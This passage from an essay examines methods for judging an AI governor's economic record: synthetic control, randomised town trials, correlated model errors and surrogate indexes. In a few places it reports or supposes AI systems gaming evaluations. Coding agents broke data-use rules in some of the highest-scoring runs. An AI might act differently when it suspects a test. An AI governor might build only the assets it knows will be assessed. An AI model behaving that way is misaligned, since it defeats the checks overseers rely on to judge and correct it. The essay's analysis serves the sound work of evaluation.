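The gap between Venezuela and its blend is a poor measure of how well Chávez managed the economy. Absher and colleagues estimate the combined effect of a political outsider coming to power, concentrating authority in the presidency, trying to stay indefinitely and distrusting markets. They add that the previous governments had performed badly, which opened the way for these leaders.

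The gap also includes the effects of how other people react to a leader. According to the essay *Wounded Tiger*, Chávez's opponents attempted a coup in 2002 and later called a national strike, which deepened the recession. The essay argues that Chávez provoked them and then blamed them for the state of the economy. The five-year shortfall of $3,500 came soon after the strike. The strike probably wouldn't have happened without Chávez as president, so the regime did cause that part of the loss, but that part is better evidence of political conflict than of economic skill.

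Some of Venezuela's trouble began long before Chávez. Spanakos, reviewing *Venezuela Before Chávez*, says its main lesson is that structural problems hidden by the oil wealth of the 1970s had set the country up for catastrophe. A blend of other countries would capture those problems only if those countries had similar ones that became acute at about the same time.

An AI governor would also arrive alongside other changes. Its province might get new computer systems, a team of engineers from the developer, more attention from auditors and an influx of curious investors. If the investors alone added a percentage point to growth, the province would pull ahead of its blend even if the AI's decisions were no better than its predecessor's. A boycott by other countries would make the province fall behind, again for reasons that had little to do with those decisions.

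Evaluators could separate some of these influences through their choice of comparison places. If the blend consists of provinces that got the same computer systems and the same AI as an adviser but kept human ministers in charge, the gap mostly reflects the handover of authority. If it consists of provinces that got neither the systems nor the AI, the gap reflects the combined effect of the systems, the AI's advice and the handover. The donor pool therefore helps determine which "different governor" the AI is being compared with.

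The gap also includes local luck. If noise is 2.6 points and governors differ by one point, beating the blend by two points a year for five years implies a governor effect of only about 0.9 points. Studying many similar governments together reduces this problem, but it estimates the effect of a type of government rather than of one governor. According to the course notes *Syntetic Control*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2020) studied 50 populist leaders and found that output per person was 10% lower after 15 years than it would have been under a plausible non-populist leader.

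### Choices that change the answer

Evaluators have to choose the donor pool, the characteristics to match, the years to include and the data source. Reasonable people will choose differently, and if the governor is controversial, they may be tempted to choose whatever gives the answer they want.

A published study attributed about 70 extra homicides a year in Philadelphia to the policies of a single official, the progressive prosecutor Larry Krasner. *Debate over effect of reduced prosecutions on urban homicides* (2023) describes how other researchers reanalyzed the question with different versions of the data and models. In quite a few reasonable versions, the policies appeared to reduce homicides, though the estimates were often too uncertain to rule out no effect.

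The software can also be wrong. In April 2026, Xu acknowledged an error in gsynth, a package for a related method, in *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*. When chance fluctuations in one year carry over into the next, which is common in economic data, older versions could make estimates look far more certain than they were. Xu had released a fix in December 2025 but said in the response that it did not fully solve the problem for one of the affected methods.

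Synthetic control makes manipulation harder because its weights depend only on data from before the change. Evaluators can calculate and publish the weights before the AI governor takes office, so neither its supporters nor its critics can adjust the blend after seeing the results. The blend could still turn out to be a poor comparison.

### Which places would choose an AI governor?

Unlike a leader's death in office, appointing an AI governor is a deliberate decision, and the reasons for it may also affect growth.

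A province may be willing to try an AI governor because it is in crisis, and the crisis can then distort comparisons with other places. Chile under Augusto Pinochet, who seized power in 1973, illustrates the problem. *Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (2022) reports that Chilean income per person was well below that of a synthetic Chile, a blend of other countries, for at least 15 years after the coup. But Ormeno and Korolev (2024), in *Synthetic Control Method with Pre-Trends*, show that Chile and the blend had begun to diverge before Pinochet took power, so some of the apparent effect of his government may have come from troubles that were already under way. The estimates also change a lot depending on which countries and years researchers include.

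Matching on a long history can't solve this if the crisis is recent. Suppose a province closely tracks its blend of comparison places for 25 years, then suffers a banking collapse, and its voters install an AI governor a year later. The blend has had no banking collapse, so it can't show how the province would have recovered without the AI governor. Evaluators would need places that had similar collapses and kept their human governments, and there may be very few of them.

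An unusually well-run province is hard to match for a different reason, because an average of other places can't be higher than the highest of them. Switzerland had the highest output per person in Abadie and colleagues' sample for most of the years before 1990. In their 2011 draft, its best synthetic version consisted entirely of the United States, which still didn't match. The United Arab Emirates, which has plans for agentic AI, would probably be hard to match too, because few countries are wealthy oil exporters with mostly foreign populations.

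Comparing growth rates instead of income levels sometimes helps with such places, although growth rates are noisier. But this can't remove the effect of an advantage that arrives at the same time as the AI. If a province has just elected energetic reformers and they appoint an AI governor, growth may rise because of their other reforms.

Businesses may also react early. If a province announces in January that an AI will take over in December, some firms will invest or leave in the meantime. In such cases, Abadie advises dating the change from before anyone could have started reacting to it. For an AI governor, that could mean the date of the announcement, or earlier if the plan leaked.

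### When the neighbours copy

Other provinces would probably copy a successful AI governor, and the more they gained from doing so, the more the comparison would understate its effect. Suppose the governor finds a faster way to approve building permits, which adds two points a year to its province's growth. Provinces that make up 60% of the blend copy the method and gain one point each. The blend then grows 0.6 points faster, and the governor's measured effect falls from 2 points to 1.4.

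Luring firms away from places in the blend has the opposite effect, because their growth then counts twice in the gap.

Evaluators could leave out every neighbour, but neighbours are often the best comparisons because they share the province's weather, customers and recessions. The German study had this problem with Austria. A sensible compromise might be to calculate the gap with and without the neighbours and see how much it changes, but if the fit is much worse without them, the second figure won't be very reliable.

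### When AI changes every economy

If advances in AI are transforming every economy when the first AI governors take office, every comparison place will be affected too. A boom that was larger in some places than in others would distort the gap between the AI-governed place and its comparison, just as it distorts a comparison with the region's average. Matching places on a long history of outcomes wouldn't prevent this.

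Abadie describes a simple model that explains why. Leaving out measured characteristics such as schooling, it treats each place's result in a given year as the sum of three things:

result = shared trend + (the place's sensitivity × that year's shock) + local noise

The sensitivities are not directly observable. A blend that has followed a province through several oil shocks and interest rate changes probably has about the same sensitivity to both. But if there has never been an AI boom, the old data contain no information about how sensitive the province or the blend is to one.

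Suppose a province has many office workers, while its blend consists mainly of farming regions. The province and the blend grew at the same rate for 30 years. An AI boom then adds four points to annual growth in the province but only one and a half in the blend. The province would pull ahead by two and a half points a year under any government, but someone using this method would credit the governor with the whole gap. A placebo test may not reveal the mistake, because none of the farming regions will have a similar gap.

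Evaluators can reduce this error by matching places on things likely to determine how much they gain from AI, such as the share of office jobs, the electricity supply and how much local businesses already use AI. They could also wait until the boom has lasted several years before appointing the governor, so that the blend must also match the province's early gains. Waiting would delay the benefits of a good governor, and it would help only if the later stages of the boom resembled the earlier ones.

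The number of comparison places would also shrink as AI governors spread, because a place that appoints one can no longer serve as a comparison. If 12 of the 19 comparison provinces appointed one, the smallest possible p-value for the original province would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8. The seven remaining provinces might have kept human governors because they were doing well without AI or because they lacked the computers to run it.

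Having more AI-governed provinces would also help because evaluators could average the gaps across them. Absher and colleagues did this with their four countries. Each had 24 comparison countries, so they could combine the placebo results in 331,776 ways, and the number of placebos no longer limited how small the p-value could be. But the combinations reuse the same 24 countries, so they contain much less information than 331,776 independent placebos would.

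Many of the remaining human governments would presumably be taking advice from AI. This would make it impossible to estimate how the province would have done without any AI, but it could make the donor pool more useful for judging a staged handover, where the aim is to measure the effect of giving an AI authority when it already gives advice. Officials would need to record how much each government relied on the advice, since a minister who accepts every recommendation differs little from an AI governor.

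To preserve a comparison, officials would have to persuade some provinces, ideally chosen by lot, to keep human governments for years. This would get harder as the evidence in favour of AI governors grew, because those provinces would be waiting for something that already seemed to be helping their neighbours.

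## Would randomised trials with many copies of one AI settle the question faster?

Matching can correct only for differences between places that show up in past data. Assigning the AI by lottery also guards against differences that don't. If 50 towns agree to take part and officials draw lots to decide which half get the AI, a town in crisis is as likely to end up in one group as in the other.

One AI system could govern 25 towns at once, and officials could switch it on and off by the year or by policy area. Nobody could run a randomised trial of this kind on a single human leader, because a mayor can govern only one town at a time, and putting 25 mayors in 25 towns would test 25 different people.

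### Fifty towns instead of one

Suppose growth varies by 3.5 points a year for reasons outside the governor's control, and the AI adds one point. With one town, evaluators need 96 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 50 towns whose outside influences are unrelated, they need about two years, because the variance of the towns' average growth is a fiftieth of the variance for one town.

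Towns in the same country don't have unrelated luck, though, since a recession hits them all. Let e be the yearly noise, n the number of towns and r the share of the noise variance that all the towns have in common. The variance of their average growth in one year is:

variance = e² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding towns shrinks only the second term. If r is a fifth, the average of 50 towns has about 22% of the variance of a single town, and the wait is 21 years. Using a million towns would shorten the wait only to 19 years.

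A lottery gets round this because a recession lowers growth in both groups and drops out when evaluators subtract one average from the other. Only local noise remains. If a towns have the AI and h towns have human governments, the variance of the difference in one year is:

variance = e² × (1 − r) × (1/a + 1/h)

With 25 towns in each group, the wait is about six years. The human-governed towns also supply the baseline, which the earlier calculations assumed evaluators already knew.

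| Design | Shared part of the noise | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| One AI town | Any | 96 |
| 50 AI towns | None | 2 |
| 50 AI towns | A fifth | 21 |
| 25 AI towns and 25 human towns, chosen by lot | A fifth | 6 |
| 250 AI towns and 250 human towns, chosen by lot | A fifth | Less than 1 |

Six years is close to a best case, because it assumes that evaluators have removed any permanent differences in growth between towns. A lottery favours neither group, but the 25 towns that draw the AI may still happen to be faster growers. If towns permanently differ by one point and evaluators ignore this, the wait rises to about 16 years. Subtracting each town's average growth over the previous ten years would hardly help, because luck affects those averages too. With 20 years of records, and an adjustment that weights them by their reliability, the wait falls to about eight years.

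The calculation also assumes that the AI's effect is immediate and that each year's luck is independent of the last. If half of each year's local luck carried over into the next, the trial would take about 17 years instead of six. The figure of 3.5 points comes from national economies, and a town where one factory employs a tenth of the workforce is probably much more erratic. If the noise were seven points, the trial would take about 25 years. Officials could shorten the trial somewhat by pairing similar towns, such as two seaside resorts, and tossing a coin to decide which one the AI governs.

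### Teachers and managers

Researchers have run trials like this on people with smaller jobs. Kane and Staiger (2008), for example, used one in 156 Los Angeles classrooms to check estimates of teachers' effectiveness. Evaluators could also use a lottery among towns in the same way, to check whether a cheaper method such as synthetic control gives the right answer. If it does, they could rely more on that method in places that can't hold a lottery.

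*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 555 people. Each manager led four different, randomly assigned teams of three. The teams worked on numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and their score was their result on whichever type they did worst, so managers had to notice where the team was falling behind and move people. Everyone had taken individual tests beforehand, which let the researchers adjust for each team's skill at the problems. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations.

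Even so, the scores of individual managers were noisy after four teams. On these figures, a four-team average could have a reliability as low as 0.17, about the same as a five-year growth record, and it could take 20 teams to reach 0.5. Managing 20 teams would take a person about ten hours, but an AI could manage them all at the same time.

### Switching the AI on and off

*Novel way to measure leadership skills via causal inference (and AI)?* (Stehlík, 2025) describes another leadership experiment, in which each leader solved six group puzzles with human teammates and six with AI teammates. Half of the leaders started with human teammates and half with AI teammates, so that practice would not favour either condition. Leaders' scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.81.

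Towns could take turns being governed by the AI. It would govern each town for half of the years, chosen by lot, and half of the towns at any one time. Each town's years under the AI would be compared with its other years, so permanent differences between towns would not bias the result and nobody would need to estimate them.

Alternating between an AI and a human government works only if each governor's effects start and stop with its time in charge. Suppose they switch every year and every decision takes exactly a year to affect growth. All of the AI's benefits would arrive in the human years, and evaluators would conclude that the AI lowers growth by a percentage point. They could use four-year spells and ignore the first year of each, which would raise the wait from six years to about eight. But many policies take longer than a year to work, so the design suits traffic lights and permit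 queues much better than economic growth.

Officials could also divide the AI's work by policy area. The AI might run building permits in 25 towns and rubbish collection in the other 25, and each town would serve as a comparison for the service it kept under human control. Every town would get some of the AI's help without handing over everything. The results would show how well the AI does each job, but not how well it makes trade-offs between them, which is much of what a government does.

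### Identical AIs, different results

Copies of the same AI can perform very differently in identical conditions, although the arithmetic so far assumes a single effect. In an early test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), each model ran a simulated vending machine five times, and even the best models sometimes sold nothing.

Newer models are more capable, but their results still vary from run to run. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a simulated export business ten times, always in the same market and with $80,000 to start. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in final wealth, and differences between models accounted for the other 65%. The reliability of a single run was 0.63, far better than that of a five-year growth record, and averaging ten runs raised it to 0.94.

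Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an average of $188,000, but its results had a standard deviation of $67,000, and it lost money in one of its ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $169,000 and never lost money. If results follow a bell curve, GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 40% of single-run contests between the two. Evaluators would need about 136 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

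Much of this variation seems to come from the AIs' own choices. In *AutoVend*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), each of five models managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, three times in the same market. The standard deviation of final assets was about 11% of the average for three of the models and 46% for Kimi K3. Shi and colleagues also tested a simple stock-control program that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its results varied by only 1% when they changed the random events in the market.

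Real businesses provide less evidence. Anthropic let its Claude models run a real shop in two phases, but it changed both the model and the instructions between them, so the results don't show how much two identical attempts would have differed.

So in a trial in towns, 25 copies of one AI would amount to 25 somewhat different governments. If chance in the AI's early decisions left lasting differences of one point between its towns, the wait would rise from six years to about nine. It would rise by the same amount if the human governments differed by one point and stayed in office throughout. The spread is also worth measuring for its own sake, because a town choosing a governor may care more about the one run in ten that loses money than about the average. A single pilot town would probably not reveal that risk.

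Officials should also be careful about copying whichever town did best. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked AI coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs than they did, on average, between combinations, and the researchers estimate that ranking the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Evaluators of AI governors should therefore check the most successful towns first for broken rules.

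### One flaw in every town

If 25 towns have the same governor, they also share its weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the worry that when many institutions use the same model, they make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Copies of a language model vary from run to run, so their errors won't match exactly, but they could easily misread the same economic forecast in the same way.

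Comparing the AI towns with human-governed ones doesn't remove this kind of shared noise, because the noise affects only the AI towns. Suppose the AI's common misjudgements raise or lower growth in all its towns together, with a standard deviation of one point a year. The wait then rises from six years to 14, and adding more towns can't bring it below about eight.

A flaw whose harm appears slowly would be worse, because evaluators might miss it. If the AI saves money by neglecting water pipes, all 25 towns will have lower taxes and perhaps faster growth for a decade before their pipes start to burst. During the trial, the towns would look like 25 independent successes, even though the AI had made the same mistake in all of them.

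Officials could divide the towns among several AIs, but this may help less than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends auditing how models behave, since counting providers can overstate how independent the models are.

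*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes how much such figures prove. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how often independent thinkers would agree, which they sometimes would, for example because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Under some reasonable baselines, the excess almost disappears. This criticism is fair, and it suggests using human mayors as the baseline in a trial. If the mayors fall for the same tempting mistake as the AI, it will lower growth in both groups and cancel out, so the relevant measure is how much more alike the AIs' mistakes are than the mayors'.

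### When one town's gain is another's loss

A standard trial assumes that each town's result depends only on its own governor. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) analyses trials where one participant's treatment can also affect another's result. With 50 towns and two kinds of governor, there are 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, and each town could have a different outcome under every one of them, so there is no longer a single "effect of the AI" to measure.

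Hu and colleagues simplify this by defining two averages. The direct effect is what a town's own governor does to that town, averaged over the possible assignments of the others. The indirect effect is what one town's governor does to all the other towns combined. They prove that, if a separate random draw decides each town's governor, the two add up to the effect of slightly raising every town's chance of getting the AI.

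Suppose an AI governor adds one point to its own town's growth, but 0.6 points of this come from luring firms away from the other 49 towns. The direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.6. Evaluators who compare towns with and without the AI will find a difference of about one point. If the country then gives the AI to all 50 towns, each will gain only 0.4 points, because they will be taking firms from one another. The trial would have measured the direct effect correctly, but anyone who used that result to predict the effect of expanding the scheme would overestimate the gain.

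As when neighbours copy the AI's methods, the error goes the other way if workers it has trained move to human-governed towns.

To measure the indirect effect, officials could draw lots to decide whether one town in five or four in five in each region gets the AI, then draw lots again to choose the towns. If human-governed towns do worse where they have more AI-governed neighbours, the AI is probably taking something from them. Officials could also give every town in a region the same kind of governor, which would keep most of the spillovers inside the region. This takes longer, because the same chance events often affect neighbouring towns. If the 50 towns form ten equal regions and a quarter of the local noise is common to each region, the trial takes about 12 years, twice as long as before. Neither design would detect spillovers from firms that move in from abroad.

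### Knowing about the trial, and agreeing to it

In many drug trials, neither patients nor doctors know who has the real drug and who has a placebo. Residents would normally know who governs their town, and they might behave differently because of it. Mayors in the comparison towns might work harder to avoid losing to a machine. Civil servants in the AI towns might make a special effort to help it, or to make it fail. Firms might put off investing because the AI could be gone in six years. The lottery doesn't remove these influences, because they differ between the AI towns and the comparison towns. The AI may also act differently if it suspects a test.

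Some Anthropic employees mischievously goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. People would probably try this less with a human shopkeeper, or once the novelty had worn off, so a short trial might make an AI governor look worse than it would eventually be. On the other hand, a town council watched by journalists from all over the world may behave unusually well.

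Officials could hide the difference by having a human mayor announce every decision in all 50 towns without revealing whether the AI had made it. Residents would have to agree in advance not to know who was governing them, as patients in a placebo trial agree not to know which treatment they are getting. That is a lot to ask of people in a democracy, and the secret would be hard to keep for six years.

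Consent is difficult even without secrecy. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but a resident who voted against the AI can escape it only by moving. Officials could restrict the lottery to towns that voted to take part, and the comparison between the two groups would still be fair. But it would only show how the AI does in willing towns, and reluctant ones might obstruct it. Volunteers can also be unusual. In half of their sessions, Weidmann and colleagues gave the manager's job to the people who wanted it most, and those people's teams did slightly worse than teams with managers chosen by lot.

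Towns must also be free to leave, and the unhappiest will leave first. If evaluators dropped those towns from the results, the AI would look better than it was. The usual solution is to count every town in its original group, even if it later leaves. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the measured effect. If a fifth of the AI towns went back to human government near the start, a one-point effect would look like 0.8 points, and detecting it would take nearly ten years instead of six.

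### From fifty towns to one nation

Even a perfect trial in towns would leave out much of what a national government does. Towns don't set interest rates, command armies, negotiate treaties or control borders. A national government can also rescue a town that borrows too much, but has no comparable backer itself.

Suppose governors' skill has a standard deviation of one point in both towns and nations, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. If a trial proved that the AI is one point better than a typical town governor, the best estimate of its advantage in national government would be half a point, with a 28% chance that it would do worse than a typical national governor. Adding more towns to the trial wouldn't reduce that chance, because the remaining uncertainty is about how skill in one job relates to skill in the other. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and measuring the real one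 would require letting several AIs govern several nations.

Evidence on how well small tests predict performance in bigger jobs is mixed. In the managers' experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher received 0.16 more real promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25, although only 73 people had usable career data. Weidmann and colleagues also studied a grocery chain in South America, where a test of how well people allocate scarce resources was the best predictor of managers' success, as it had been in the laboratory. But when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the AI-improved flight programs on data from a later year, only a third of the improvement remained.

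A trial in towns has the same weakness, since all 50 go through the same few years. The lottery removes a boom's direct effect on growth, but it can't show whether the AI would be as useful in a slump. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about their simulated businesses. Their ten runs give a reliable ranking of the models in one market, but testing whether the ranking holds elsewhere would require runs in many markets. For towns, that would mean repeating the trial in other countries and other decades.

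A nation could switch an AI on and off, but it would have no second nation to compare with in the same year. If it alternated between the AI and a human government, and the effects started and stopped immediately, detecting a one-percentage-point effect on growth would take 384 years. Trials are more promising for quick, routine work. If average customs delays vary by 10% from week to week and an AI cuts them by 10%, evaluators could detect this in about 31 weeks by randomly choosing each week whether the AI or humans run the queues. They couldn't do the same with a currency, a treaty or a war, because whoever took over the following week would inherit the consequences.

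## Who gets the credit when policies take decades to work?

Every new government inherits the consequences of its predecessors' decisions, some of which take years to appear. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 published studies and found that prices took 29 months on average to show the full effect of a rise in interest rates. The delay was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 months in countries that had moved from central planning to markets. If an AI governor took over interest rates in a rich country, inflation in its first two years would depend heavily on the rates set before it took over.

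Programmes for children take much longer, because the results that matter most come in adulthood. If a preschool for four-year-olds opens today, its effect on their wages at 30 can't be measured for 26 years. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reanalyses nine trials from developing countries. One trial in Colombia made conditional payments to families and followed them for 12 years. Another gave deworming treatment in Kenya and has results from 20 years later.

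Some policies look best at the start. In the 1980s, California ran a job-training programme called GAIN for people on welfare. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reports its results in Riverside County over nine years. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 11.7 percentage points in the first 18 months, but by only 6.4 points over all nine years. The paper's figures imply an effect of about two points in the last three years. A governor who launched the programme and was judged on leaving office 18 months later would have been credited with nearly twice its nine-year average effect.

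### Three governments and two projects

Suppose Government A spends five years building a railway in a province. An AI governor then takes over for five years and builds a power station. Government B governs for the next five years and changes nothing. The table shows invented figures for each project's benefits minus its costs, as a percentage of the province's annual output.

| | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
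|---|---|---|---|
| In office | Government A | AI governor | Government B |
| Railway | −1 a year | +2 a year | +2 a year |
| Power station | 0 | −1 a year | +3 a year |
| Total | −1 a year | +1 a year | +5 a year |

If evaluators attribute each year's results to whoever is in office, Government A scores −5 over its term, the AI governor +5 and Government B +25. Government B has the best record without having done anything, and Government A has the worst although its railway returned four times what it cost. The AI governor gains 10 points from the railway it inherited and loses 5 for building the power station. It would have scored higher by building nothing, even though the power station returned three times its cost.

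Comparing the province with similar places solves this problem only if those places also had a railway about to open. A synthetic control matches places on their past results, which don't yet include the effects of a half-built railway.

The studies of human leaders described earlier match results to whoever was in office at the time, which in effect assumes that a leader's influence begins and ends with the term. Suppose instead that half of each governor's effect arrives during its own term and half during its successor's, and that one governor's skill is unrelated to the next's. Even without noise, half of the variation in governors' records would come from their predecessors. With the noise of a typical democracy, a governor that beat expectations by two points a year for five years would deserve credit for about 0.3 points a year, instead of the 0.6 that the reliability formula gives.

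### Predicting late results from early ones

Doctors can't always wait to see whether a cancer treatment prolongs life, so they sometimes measure whether it shrinks the tumour. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict an outcome that will arrive much later. One surrogate rarely captures everything a policy does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index. The method has four steps:

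1. Find older records that include both the early measurements and the late outcome. They don't need to show who experienced the policy.
2. Use those records to work out how to predict the late outcome from the early measurements. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Calculate the index for everyone in a trial of the new policy, using their early measurements.
4. Subtract the average index of the people who didn't get the policy from the average index of those who did. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

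Suppose an AI governor's school reform raises ten-year-olds' reading scores by 4 points and their attendance by 5 days a year. In older records, each extra point is associated with $100 more in annual earnings at age 30, and each extra day with $20 more. Evaluators can then estimate the reform's effect on annual earnings as 4 × $100 + 5 × $20, or $500, 20 years before those earnings can be observed.

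The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the policy affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. More precisely, among people with the same background and the same early measurements, the late outcome must be unrelated to whether the policy applied to them. If the reform also makes children more confident, and confidence raises their earnings without affecting their scores or attendance, the index will not include that benefit.

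The method also assumes comparability, meaning the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in the older records and in the trial. The people who got the policy must also be similar to those who didn't, which assigning the policy by lottery ensures.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on the job-training programme. In Riverside, the programme had randomly assigned 4,405 people to training and 1,040 to a comparison group. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other Californian locations.

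| Effect in Riverside | Employment | Earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average over nine years | 6.4 points | $249 |
| Surrogate index after 18 months | 6.1 points | $239 |
| Average over the first 18 months | 11.7 points | $327 |

The index came very close to the right answer seven and a half years early. It also estimated the employment effect more precisely than the full nine years of data did, with a 35% lower standard error, because it leaves out later luck unrelated to the programme.

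This success depended on having enough early data. The index predicted an employment effect of 1.1 points from the first three months of results and 4.2 points from the first nine. The estimate changed little after 18 months, but someone using the method at the time would have needed another reason to stop there.

The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. People in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same background and early results. The index still produced a good estimate, but it might not next time. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Nearly all of the apparent precision therefore comes from the assumptions.

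Researchers have proposed building a library of early measurements that have correctly predicted late outcomes in several studies. It would help with judging an AI governor's job-training scheme if the scheme resembled the programs in those studies. But the studies would come from places governed by people, and an AI might improve the same measurements in a different way. If human governments raised reading scores by teaching children to read, and the AI raises them by drilling children for the test, the link between scores and later earnings will no longer hold.

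Bernard and colleagues ran a broader check on their nine trials, which had follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes helped. They suggest treating its estimates as a reasonable lower bound. That is reassuring for a beneficial policy, but if the index also misses some of the ways a policy does harm, it will make a harmful policy look safer than it is. They also found some evidence that the error was smaller for simpler programmes, so it may be larger for something as complex as running a province.

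### When the early signs are wrong

Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual controls on content quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. Anyone who used the first month's results as a surrogate for the long-term effect would have wrongly concluded that reducing the controls increased activity.

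*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes what happened when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

The experts mostly agreed that such reversals are rare, and that published accounts exaggerate how often they happen because reversals make better stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. But two months is very short compared with the decades some public policies take to work.

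The exceptions also matter more for government than one would expect from their number. Reversals were most common in a few areas, including content quality and games that charge players aggressively. In both, a company can get good results quickly by using up its customers' goodwill. A governor can likewise get quick results by postponing bridge repairs or selling public land. The experts also warned that a simple early measurement may predict poorly when a company makes a radical change, and appointing an AI governor would be a radical change.

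### Crediting the decision-maker

Evaluators could credit results to whoever made the decision that led to them, rather than to whoever was in office when they arrived. In the example with the railway and the power station, Government A would then score +15, the AI governor +10 and Government B zero. This is fairer, but it requires a separate estimate of the effect of every important decision. Evaluators could perhaps measure a railway's effect from passenger numbers and land prices near its stations. It would be much harder to trace a change in growth to a reform of contract law 12 years earlier.

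It can also be unclear whose decision led to the outcome. Government B scores zero for leaving the railway alone, but if a typical government would have closed it or let the track decay, Government B deserves some credit for keeping it open. Government A deserves less credit if any government would have built the railway.

When a policy has a well-known delay, evaluators could partly correct for it by shifting the period they judge. For example, they might count inflation from 29 months after an AI governor takes over interest rates until 29 months after it leaves. Some of the credit would still go to the wrong governor, because the delay varies between countries and a rate change affects prices gradually.

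### Valuing what a governor leaves behind

Companies don't treat the cost of a new factory as a loss in the year they build it, because they own a factory at the end. Evaluators could judge governments in the same way:

score = results during the term + value left at the end − value inherited at the start

In the example, the AI governor inherited a railway that would produce another 20 points of benefits by year 15. It left behind 10 points of future benefits from the railway and 15 from the power station. Its results during the term were +5, so its score is 5 + 25 − 20 = 10. This is the same answer as crediting it for its own decisions, and evaluators have it at the end of year 10, before the power station has produced anything. (The calculation ignores benefits after year 15 and treats a benefit as equally valuable whenever it arrives.)

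The method counts debts as well as assets. A governor that borrowed to pay for tax cuts would have to subtract the loan, and one that neglected its bridges would have to subtract the repair costs. That removes much of the reward for making early figures look good in ways that worsen later ones.

But the score is only as accurate as the valuations, which are forecasts. If evaluators overvalue the power station by a third, the AI governor's score rises from 10 to 15. Valuations also depend on how much evaluators discount future benefits. A benefit of $100 million in 30 years is worth about $55 million today if its value falls by 2% for each year of delay, but only about $21 million if it falls by 5%. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a long-term project was worth building, even if they agreed about everything it would do.

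Many of the most important things a government leaves behind, such as honest courts or public trust in health advice, don't have a price. An AI governor that knew which assets would be assessed would have an incentive to build those and neglect the rest. To limit this, officials could appoint independent valuers to assess some assets that hadn't been announced in advance. The valuers would still miss anything nobody had thought to measure.

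### Waiting for the results

Delayed grading makes most of these forecasts unnecessary. Evaluators would give an AI governor a provisional grade when its term ended and a final one 10 or 20 years later, when they could see what its policies had done. A good provisional grade might justify another term with the same powers, but wider powers would have to wait for the final grade.

Waiting doesn't separate the governor's effect from everything else, though. By year 20, the province will have had several more governments and perhaps a recession or two, and the results will reflect all of these as well as chance.

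Randomised trials of individual policies handle this better. If an AI governor introduces a preschool programme in half of its districts, chosen at random, researchers can compare the two groups of children for decades, and later governments and recessions will mostly affect both groups alike. The experts at the industry workshop concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Officials could allow the AI to start large programmes only if it ran such trials. But children in the other districts would have to wait, and the trial would lose much of its value if a later government extended the programme to everyone.

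### The AI may be gone by then

Developers now replace AI models far faster than policies take effect. According to the Chinese technology report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Its Claude Opus models came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, about two months apart. If an AI governor switched to each new version at that pace, about 30 versions would hold office during a five-year term.

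Customers switch quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports figures from the software company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. A ministry would probably switch more slowly than a software team, but it couldn't always keep a model for as long as it liked. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a retirement date of 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, less than 15 months after the date in the model's identifier, 1 November 2025. Developers got two months' notice. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly one year after the date in its identifier.

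If a model retired after one year had raised interest rates on its first day, then given the average delay, the full effect on prices would appear about 17 months after its retirement. The results of a preschool programme would arrive decades too late to affect any decision about the model that started it.

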